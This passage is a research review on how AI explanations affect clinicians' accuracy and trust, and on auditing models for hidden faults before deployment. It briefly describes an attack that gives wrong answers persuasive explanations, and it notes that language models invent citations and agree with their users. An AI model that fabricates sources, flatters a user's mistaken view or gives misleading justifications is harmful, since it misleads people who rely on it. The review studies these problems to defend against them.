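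### A model with a systematic bias

The AI in both of these experiments made few mistakes. Another experiment, in 13 US states, tested whether explanations protect people from a model that makes systematic errors. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients in acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians first worked without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw three cases with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting level, in percentage points.

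| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by an estimated 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have slightly increased the harm or prevented more than half of it. Even at the favourable end of that interval, the clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

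Based on the central estimates, showing clinicians predictions alone would lower overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from the biased model. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third. Both thresholds are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that a hospital would gain more from finding and removing a systematic bias than from explaining each biased prediction. As with the Epic Sepsis Model, clinicians who see one case at a time are unlikely to notice the pattern themselves.

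### Written reasoning and lists of diagnoses

Unlike a heatmap, written advice can include an argument for a doctor to follow. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one scan, and had them type in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, a language model much weaker than today's. One of these groups saw a bare answer, another saw step-by-step reasoning that led to an answer, and the third saw a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

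| Advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Agreement with wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0–30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3–80.0% |

Where the last column gives a range, the lower figure is for cases in which the diagnosis was wrong but the accompanying text was correct.

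Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only an answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped them judge when the model was wrong. The figures support this when the reasoning group is compared with the group that saw lists, but not with the answer-only group, which agreed with wrong diagnoses about as often. The reasoning group accepted more correct diagnoses than the answer-only group. It accepted 90.8% of them when the reasoning was correct and 94.0% when it contained errors, so its members do not seem to have checked every step.

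Spitzer and colleagues also found that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. In that situation, anything that makes doctors accept more of a model's answers tends to raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them recognise mistakes.

Part of the 7.2-point gain may have come from more accurate answers by the model. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 15 when it gave only the answer. If radiologists accept about nine in ten correct answers, the one extra correct answer could raise their accuracy by up to 4.5 points, more than half of the gain.

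Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats explained the gain from showing its reasoning. Showing the reasoning still gave better results than showing only the answer in a statistical model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this second check drops the cases in which the advice was likely to make the most difference. The reasoning may well have helped, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gain would remain with a model that was equally accurate in every format.

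The poor result for lists is more surprising, since doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other options. The lists also always had five entries, so doctors could not tell from the length when the AI was less certain, as they could with lists that grow longer in doubtful cases.

### Tumour grades and drug doses

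Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), compared 16 ways of producing heatmaps to explain their AI's outputs and used the one that best reflected how the AI reached them. They then asked 35 neurosurgeons, including trainees, to judge from brain scans whether a glioma, a type of brain tumour, was of the highest grade (a glioblastoma) or a lower grade. For each of 25 scans, the surgeons gave an answer, could revise it after seeing the AI's answer, and could revise it again after seeing the heatmap.

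The surgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the heatmap, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The AI was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88%), so the surgeons could have done about as well by copying it. Jin and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps did not help because they gave no reasons or clinical features that would let a doctor recognise a wrong output. The surgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heatmap agreed with their own judgement. In two of the published examples, the average rating was 3.1 for a correct output and 4.1 for a wrong one, so a sensible-looking heatmap was not a reliable sign of a correct answer.

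In a review of 51 studies with clinicians, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) note that 31% of the changes these surgeons made because of the explanations were wrong. The heatmaps may also have had less effect because the surgeons saw them only after deciding whether to follow the AI.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Compared with doses chosen without AI, an AI recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour, and a recommendation with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml per hour. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount with and without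 the explanation. Because nobody knows the best doses for these patients, the experiment could measure how far the AI influenced the doctors, but not whether they relied on it too much or too little.

The explanation did little to help doctors check a dose. The AI had sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. The explanation listed the five readings closest to the average for the patient's group. This showed why the patient belonged in the group but not why patients in that group should get that dose. Several doctors said the listed readings did not seem physiologically plausible. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI, so asking for these ratings would not have revealed the AI's influence.

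*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) scored insulin doses against those recommended by three specialists. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds, at least a week apart: without AI, with the AI's dose, and with the AI's dose and an explanation.

| | Average error, in units of insulin | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
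|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The explanation did not reduce the error significantly compared with the AI's dose alone. The improvement over no AI was significant, but it came mainly from the four junior clinicians. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the clinicians saw the same patients in every round. The senior clinicians became more confident although their doses hardly improved.

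He and colleagues then tested whether the content of the explanations mattered. In ten cases they kept the AI's dose but randomly shuffled the reasons and their weights in the explanation, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were worst affected. The clinicians were therefore responding to what the explanations contained. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop may mean only that nonsensical reasons made the clinicians less confident, as they should.

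The genuine explanations could also have hidden faults in the model, because he and colleagues had added rules that pushed them towards accepted medical knowledge. With these rules, the explanations' top ten reasons included 80.6% of those that specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%. But the rules discouraged, for example, any explanation in which falling blood sugar was a reason for more insulin. If the model itself had learned to raise insulin when blood sugar fell, the rules could have hidden that fault from the clinicians.

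### When explanations help

The largest improvement came in the task where the explanation was easiest to check. A factory worker can look at the marked part of a circuit board and compare it with a picture of a faultless board to see whether a component is missing. A radiologist can also inspect a marked spot, but it may show only an ambiguous shadow. A single spot on a scan is not enough to grade a tumour, and a list of readings does not show what dose a patient needs. The experiments differ in many other ways, so ease of checking is a plausible but unproven reason for the larger improvement.

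A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a similar contrast in prostate scans. Radiologists in one study rated heatmaps poorly, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In another, explanations based on features that radiologists use improved their scoring of the scans. These studies had only ten and seven radiologists. The review concludes that examples of similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations based on clinical features look more promising than heatmaps. However, Haag found no such advantage for similar cases or counterfactuals, and the largest study behind the review's conclusion tested 118 people who were not medical experts. The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but some of those gains came from the AI rather than its explanations. For example, only the last 0.8 points of the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% followed the heatmap.

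Expertise does not have a consistent effect. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with members of the public, heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 for the workers. The picture of a faultless board gave both groups most of what they needed to check the AI. Clinicians checking an insulin dose have no such picture and must judge the reasons from medical knowledge. The junior clinicians had more room to improve than their senior colleagues, but they were also less able to recognise a faulty explanation. Inexperienced hospital staff may therefore benefit more than senior staff from good explanations but also be harmed more by bad ones.

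Some AI errors are also much easier to catch than others. Senoner and colleagues mention that dust and changes in lighting can cause wrong outputs in factories. If a heatmap marks a speck of dust, the worker can see at once that the board is sound. But a biased medical model may highlight a reasonable part of the lung and still give the wrong diagnosis.

Researchers seldom test explanations on errors of this kind. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only six set out to measure whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong outputs. Two found an improvement, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect. In one of the two that found harm, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of cases even when the researchers had deliberately chosen cases that it got wrong. The two studies that found an improvement, with ten and 16 clinicians, used unusual designs.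 One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heatmap. The review also cites a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce overreliance, even when the researchers added numerical details.

Participants in both of Senoner and colleagues' experiments also saw more defects or lesions than they would in ordinary work, because 14% of the images showed one. Suppose that only 1% of boards were defective, and that workers still found the same share of defects and rejected the same share of good boards. In 1,000 boards, workers without heatmaps would find about eight of the ten defects and reject about 48 good boards. Workers with heatmaps would find about nine and reject about four good boards. Most of the heatmaps' benefit would then come from avoiding waste. But these rates might change,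 because people who rarely see a defect may stop looking carefully at the heatmap.

Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work, and their results differ. One, at three medical centres, found that an AI with explanations made doctors significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries from ultrasound. In another, 45 emergency doctors received an AI's reading of chest X-rays, with heatmaps, while treating patients during the COVID-19 pandemic. The AI was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. They could also examine the patient and order other tests, so the AI may have added little to what they already knew.

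## How explanations change operators' trust

People tend to trust an AI system slightly more when it explains itself. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers on explainability and trust from 2017 to 2024, and combined the 90 of 1,305 studies that reported suitable statistics. The correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% interval 0.174 to 0.218), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

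### What a correlation of 0.196 means

Explainability statistically accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust, which is the square of the correlation. Suppose 100 doctors rate the quality of the hospital alert's explanations and how much they trust the alert. With this correlation, about 28 of the 50 doctors who rate the explanations higher would also be among the 50 who trust the alert most, compared with 25 by chance. Atf and Lewis call the relationship moderate in some places and weak in others, but it is weak by the scale they use.

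The studies' results also varied. About 78% of this variation seems to reflect real differences between the studies, for example in the systems or in how researchers measured trust. Based on the published figures, the true correlation in another study of this kind could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.37. Explanations may therefore go with noticeably more trust in some settings and barely more in others.

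The meta-analysis did not compare trust with performance, so it does not show that the systems deserved the extra trust. The same correlation could appear if the systems were good and users had been too cautious, or if the systems were bad and users were misled by the explanations. It is also unclear how much of the correlation is causal. When the same people rate both a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who like the system for some other reason may rate both highly. Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on trustworthiness, which they can control, even if trust does not immediately follow.

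### Why measures of trust disagree

A hospital could ask its doctors how much they trust an AI alert, which Raees and Papangelis call perceived trust, or count how often they follow it, which they call demonstrated trust. To learn whether doctors trust the alert when they should not, the hospital has to count how often they follow it when it is wrong. When a recommendation is a number, such as a dose, researchers can also measure how close the operator's final figure is to it.

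These measures can give different results for the same people. Raees and Papangelis point out that someone may rate a system highly because it usually agrees with them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people follow advice for reasons other than trust, such as saving time, reducing their workload or avoiding risks.

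In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave each of 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional cases with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The recommendations were deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it from 1 to 7 before learning whether it was right. After adjusting for other factors, trust was 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones. Participants still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748), and they rejected or failed to answer 16% of the right ones.

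On average, participants trusted wrong advice less but still followed it half the time. This doesn't prove that individuals followed advice they distrusted, because the people who followed it may not have noticed anything wrong. The AI was also wrong far more often than any system a hospital would knowingly buy. Still, a hospital that relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed how often staff followed bad advice.

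### Warranted trust

Trust can also be at the right level for the wrong reason. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines trust in an AI as the belief that it will keep to a particular "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses or protecting patients' data. The user must also have something to lose if the AI fails. Trust is warranted when the AI's trustworthiness causes it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted in this sense.

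Suppose a doctor trusts an alert because a famous university developed it, and the alert happens to be good. The level of trust is appropriate, but it would stay the same if an update made the alert worse. Researchers could therefore test whether trust is warranted by making the system worse, changing nothing else and seeing whether trust falls.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust is based on reasoning that users can observe, and extrinsic trust is based on how the system behaves. A doctor who has followed 50 alerts and seen what happened to the patients has grounds for extrinsic trust. Explanations are supposed to justify intrinsic trust, but they can raise trust without giving the operator any useful information.

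### Empty explanations

If the alert's explanation reads "this patient's data match patterns associated with deterioration", it doesn't help the doctor tell right alerts from wrong ones, because the same sentence would be true of every alert. It may still be reassuring. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), cite 2019 work by Eiband and colleagues to support the view that explanations can convince people whatever their content. They suggest two reasons. People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is open about how it works, or they may wrongly feel that they understand the system.

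The content of an explanation does sometimes matter. For example, explanations of insulin doses were less helpful to clinicians when the reasons were shuffled. Hunsicker and colleagues tested whether people would use an explanation's content to catch errors. They asked 218 people, about 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each participant saw the applicants' CVs and an AI's suitability scores, three accurate and three 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five factors, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score.

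When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were too low as well. For one applicant, the chart showed the final grade as a strong disadvantage and English as a smaller one, although the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV would have seen the mistake.

| | Accurate scores | Scores 40% too low |
|---|---|---|
| How unexpected the score was (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
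| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between the participant's rating and the AI's score, in points | 14.7 | 26.9 |

Trust fell when the scores got worse, so it was at least partly warranted. People who saw explanations felt that they understood the system better than people who saw none (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they were no more surprised by the wrong scores and trusted them no less. Their own ratings were also closer to the wrong scores, and the published correlations imply a difference of between four and five points. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate.

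Hunsicker and colleagues had expected explanations to expose the errors, but they found the opposite effect on behaviour. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating, though it is plausible. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have seen, even when they doubt it, and the five biased bars may have acted as further evidence for the low score. The influence of the number may also explain why trust and behaviour diverged. Surprise at the score fully accounted for the drop in trust but for less than half of the change in distance. Even when scores were accurate, participants' ratings differed from them by about 15 points on average.

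### Fluent and persuasive explanations

Language models also pose a problem because they write well whether or not they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how citations, an orderly structure and a confident tone make a model sound like an expert, so that users mistake polish for reliability. They mention lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. A citation normally shows that someone has looked up the source, and the lawyers seem to have taken it that way. Models also tend to agree with their users, which makes an explanation more convincing to the very person who is mistaken.

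An attacker could exploit this by changing only the explanations a system gives for its wrong answers. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how much people would trust such answers. Each of the 205 participants saw 40 questions from a standard test of AI knowledge, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Ten answers were correct and had valid explanations, while the other 30 were wrong and had explanations designed to make them credible. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

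| | Trust in correct answers | Trust in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 |
| Participant relied on own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 4.76 | 5.10 |
| Business and management | 4.56 | 5.07 |
| Mathematics and logic | 4.98 | 3.95 |
| Politics and history | 5.00 | 3.71 |

Participants named the explanation as their reason in about 65% of ratings. In those cases they trusted wrong and correct answers almost equally, and the difference of 0.06 was not statistically significant. Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on an explanation cannot tell when the answer is wrong.

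That conclusion is probably too strong. Someone who spotted a wrong answer may have credited their own knowledge, which would exclude them from the first row of the table. Across all the reasons people gave, trust was 0.37 points higher for correct answers. The experiment also had no group that saw the answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much trust the explanations added.

The results for medicine are more worrying, because people trusted wrong answers more than correct ones, as they also did on hard questions. These participants were not doctors, and a doctor would recognise many of the false claims. But a doctor who asks an AI for help is often near the limit of what they know, which makes them more like the participants. Trust fell less for wrong answers among participants aged 18 to 24 than in any older group.

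Fan and colleagues suggest that systems check every number and citation in an explanation against a source and mark each as verified or unverifiable, but they did not test this. Such checks would have caught the lawyers' invented cases, but would help less with an explanation that draws a bad conclusion from real figures.

### Making the operator think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people decide whether to follow an AI's advice based on a general impression of how competent it is, and seldom examine each explanation. If so, improving the explanations will not help much unless something also makes people read them. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements, and Buçinca and colleagues adapted the idea to AI advice.

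They asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals, pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. One group had no AI. Two saw an AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was uncertain. The remaining three groups saw the same explanation under different conditions:

- The first made their own decision and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion.
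- The second waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- The third saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Taken together, these three designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the explanation at once, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals they would have judged better alone. The designs that reduced overreliance most were also those people found hardest, liked least and trusted least. A hospital that surveyed its staff to choose between them could therefore pick the design that lets the most errors through.

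The benefit was greater for people who enjoy mental effort. This is a drawback, since those people are probably the most likely to check a recommendation anyway. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, designs that make people think also improved reliance, as did second opinions, while feature attributions, similar cases and uncertainty figures had no clear effect.

The time lost depends on the setting. If a doctor receives 40 alerts in a shift, a 30-second wait for each adds up to 20 minutes. Having the doctor decide before seeing the recommendation would work for a radiologist, who looks at the scan anyway, but not for an alert meant to draw attention to a patient nobody is watching. A hospital could delay only the recommendations where a mistake would have serious consequences, and show the patient's notes during the wait.

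### Trust after a mistake

In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, the AI's first four recommendations were right and the next two were wrong. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 for the fourth recommendation to 3.56 for the fifth. Nobody had yet told the participants that the fifth was wrong, so they were reacting to the advice itself. Over all 21 cases, trust kept declining in this set but not in the other, although both contained the same number of errors. The sets differed in their cases, the order of later errors and whether there was a time limit, so the experiment cannot show why trust kept declining in only one. It does suggest that trust does not always change in the same way after a mistake. Choudhury and colleagues cite other experiments in which trust was hard to rebuild after a poor start and sometimes fell even as the system improved.

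Fan and colleagues report that trust dropped to about 2 after people had detected ten wrong answers in a row, and rose above 5.8 after ten correct ones. But they counted a wrong answer as detected if the participant had given it a trust rating of 3 or less. Someone who has given ten low ratings in a row is likely to give another, whatever the cause, so the drop may reflect which participants had such a run more than any loss of trust.

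Explanations may soften the effect of a mistake while it is being corrected. Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, had 80 students play patients with stomach pains over six simulated weeks. An AI first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause, and later changed its diagnosis to coeliac disease. One group received an explanation each week, including a chart of how likely each disease was. Another received only a general introduction warning that the AI starts with the most likely diagnosis and may have to revise it. A third received neither.

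Satisfaction fell around the change of diagnosis, and the weekly explanations helped mainly at that point. The warning did not reduce the fall, although people who had received it understood better at the end why the AI had changed its diagnosis. The evidence for an effect on trust is weaker, since the overall effect of explanations was borderline and not clearly larger when the diagnosis changed. The participants were playing patients, and a doctor who had acted on the first diagnosis might be harder to reassure.

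Explaining a mistake can also make things worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes research on chatbots that apologised for sexist answers and explained what caused them. Some participants thought the chatbot was making excuses by blaming its training data. The paper also cites evidence that explanations repair trust more when a failure was unexpected, and other evidence that they do not repair it at all.

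Whether trust should recover depends on the mistake. In Alam and Mueller's scenario, the first diagnosis was the best one available at the time, so losing trust in the AI would have been unwarranted. If the hospital alert fails because of a faulty laboratory machine, staff need to know which days and readings were affected so that they can ignore the alerts based on those readings and keep using the rest. If the explanation is only an assurance that the problem has been fixed, staff have no way to check whether they should trust the alerts again.

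### Whether explanations can calibrate trust

Jacovi and colleagues give a good argument that explanations can help operators know when to trust a system, even if the system itself does not improve. Suppose an alert is right for nine in ten surgical patients but only one in ten maternity patients. If there are equally many of each, it is right half the time overall, and a doctor who knows only that figure has no reason to follow it. But if explanations show that the alert relies heavily on pulse, which pregnancy raises, the doctor can work out that it will often be wrong on the maternity ward. By accepting the alert for surgical patients and rejecting it for maternity patients, the doctor would be right 90% of the time.

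A table of results for each ward would achieve the same thing without an explanation, but only if someone thinks to divide the results by ward and there are enough past cases to count. An explanation could point to a weakness that nobody had thought to look for.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* argues against relying on explanations to build trust. An explanation that reports everything a complex model does would overwhelm the operator, while one simple enough to follow must leave out or distort much of it, and so gives a false sense of understanding. The paper adds that people come to trust systems through experience anyway. It therefore proposes that experts test and certify a system's outputs, as medicine did with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people used safely for decades although nobody fully understood how it worked.

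Certification would help set the general level of trust, and many hospitals would gain more from it than from better charts. But doctors would still trust every alert equally. Simple explanations also need not mislead, as the circuit-board heatmaps showed.

The dispute is easier to settle with a measure that separates calibration from persuasion. An explanation that only persuades raises acceptance of right and wrong recommendations alike, while one that calibrates trust widens the gap between them:

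gain = (A_right − A_wrong) with explanations − (A_right − A_wrong) without

In Senoner and colleagues' experiments, heatmaps widened the gap between the share of correct recommendations that operators accepted and the share of wrong ones they accepted. The gap grew by 15.6 percentage points for factory workers, from 79.9 to 95.5. It grew by only 2.8 points for radiologists, from 30.1 to 32.9, because they accepted more of the wrong recommendations as well as more of the correct ones. In the hiring study, where people adjusted a score instead of accepting or rejecting it, the equivalent gap narrowed.

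## Finding dangerous faults before a system is used

Doctors who see one alert at a time seldom notice that a model is systematically wrong, and explanations have done little to change that. Specialists who inspect the model before a hospital adopts it are better placed to find such errors, because they have weeks instead of minutes and can compare thousands of cases. They can also repair the model or reject it.

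### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project in the mid-1990s that built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a fixed weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The project still rejected the networks, because a separate program that learned readable rules had found a disturbing rule in the data that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die.

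The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die described the data correctly. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that rated them as low risk would have recommended sending them home, without the treatment that had kept them alive.

Accuracy figures could not reveal this because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. If 5% of asthma patients die when they go to intensive care and 15% would die at home, a model that predicts 5% looks perfect on the test data. A model that predicts 15% looks badly wrong, even though a doctor needs that figure when deciding whether to send someone home. Caruana (2022) likewise argues that the unedited model is right for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone bases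 treatment on it.

The researchers knew several ways to remove the asthma fault from the networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients. They still rejected the networks because they could not tell what other faults the networks had. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, where anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

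Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, which has a readable curve for each input, to data from 14,199 of the patients. They added ten terms for pairs of inputs, bringing the total to 56. The model's AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks' AUC had been about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these patients, so the readable model was roughly as accurate as the networks.

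It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the fault was easy to edit out. The model adds up a score from all its terms and converts it to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a patient's other terms add up to s = −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. If asthma contributes −0.5, the risk drops to 6%. An editor can set the asthma term to zero, which restores the 10%, or redraw it as +0.5, which gives 15%. Neither change alters the rest of the model. But the data cannot show whether +0.5 is the right value, because they contain little evidence of how asthma patients fare without intensive care, so the editor has to rely on medical knowledge.

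The other curves revealed two more suspicious terms that researchers on the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients too received earlier or more intensive care. Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate further before editing either term. The model also gave a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, probably because doctors do not order the test for people who look well. A hospital alert that relies on the hour of a blood test would have a similar fault, and a curve for the hour would show it.

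An expert can read the 56 terms of Caruana and colleagues' first model in an afternoon. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000. For each of three patients, they presented only the six terms that added most to the risk. That is a reasonable way to explain a prediction but a poor way to search for faults. The asthma term, for example, would not appear on such a list because it lowered the risk.

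### Markings on chest X-rays

An X-ray has no named inputs that a person could read through to find a fault. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built networks in the same way. Their images of COVID-19 came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken from scientific publications and websites, and their images without it came from a collection of 112,120 at a single US hospital. A network could therefore label every one of these images correctly by using any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the style of lettering.

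The networks did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. This drop showed that something was wrong before anyone had looked at an explanation. Heatmaps then suggested a cause. They sometimes marked the lungs, but they often marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, and the edges of the picture.

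To confirm this, the researchers swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. In their published example, the marker from the COVID-19 image raised the predicted log-odds of COVID-19 in the other image by 13.85, enough to take a prediction from 1% to more than 99.9%. Only about four in 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

Testing at another hospital does not catch every fault of this kind, because the same false cue may also predict the disease there. Patients with COVID-19 tended to be positioned differently in both the American and the Spanish images, so a network that used position would have kept some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, and that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study supports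 requiring tests of those explanations as well, because the heatmap was only suspicious until the swap provided evidence of a fault.

### Doctors and generated images

A heatmap can highlight a letter in the corner of an image, but it can't show that a classifier relies on a property of the whole image, such as its tint. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined whether five classifiers that assess skin lesions, including two consumer smartphone apps, relied on such properties. The researchers tested how the classifiers distinguished melanoma, the deadliest common form of skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it.

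For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to turn a photograph into two realistic versions, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the rating. Two dermatologists then independently compared thousands of these images without knowing which version was which, and described the differences in their own words.

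The most common difference was the darkness of the lesion, which dermatologists also use in diagnosis. But for one classifier, the dermatologists noted pinker surrounding skin in 42% of the pairs, and the researchers found no medical literature that treats this as a sign of either a benign or a malignant lesion. To check this, they shifted the colour of all 20,260 photographs in one collection. A pinker tint lowered one classifier's malignancy score by up to 0.17 and raised the score of one of the apps, so a different lamp or camera could change the diagnosis.

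In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin made all five classifiers more likely to rate a lesion as malignant. The generated images do not show whether the classifiers responded to skin tone or to dim lighting, but either could produce more false alarms for people with dark skin.

The method's main strength is that nobody had to suspect the tint in advance. But it finds only what a dermatologist can notice and describe, and it requires a lot of the dermatologist's time. It also requires a copy of the classifier, and the developers of several other well-known classifiers declined to provide theirs. A hospital has more leverage because it can make access a condition of buying.

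### Faults that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what inspectors can find when they don't already suspect a particular fault. They planted false cues in training images. In one case they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to judge age by the tag. Other networks learned to rely on stripes or a blurred background. The researchers counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

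When an image contained the tag, heatmaps marked it even for networks that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each heatmap resembled one that marked the tag alone, where 1 means identical. In a task of recognising dog breeds, four heatmap methods scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and between 0.73 and 0.81 for networks that did not, so an inspector who saw the tag marked would have learned almost nothing about whether the network relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

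The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Only some of them knew that the model might rely on false cues. The table shows the median answers.

| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
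|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores leaned against using the faulty model. A concept score measures how much the output depends on something, such as a hospital tag, that the inspector defines with example pictures. Without a warning, every type of explanation raised some doubt, lowering the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 still falls short of rejection, so a team with a launch date would probably go ahead.

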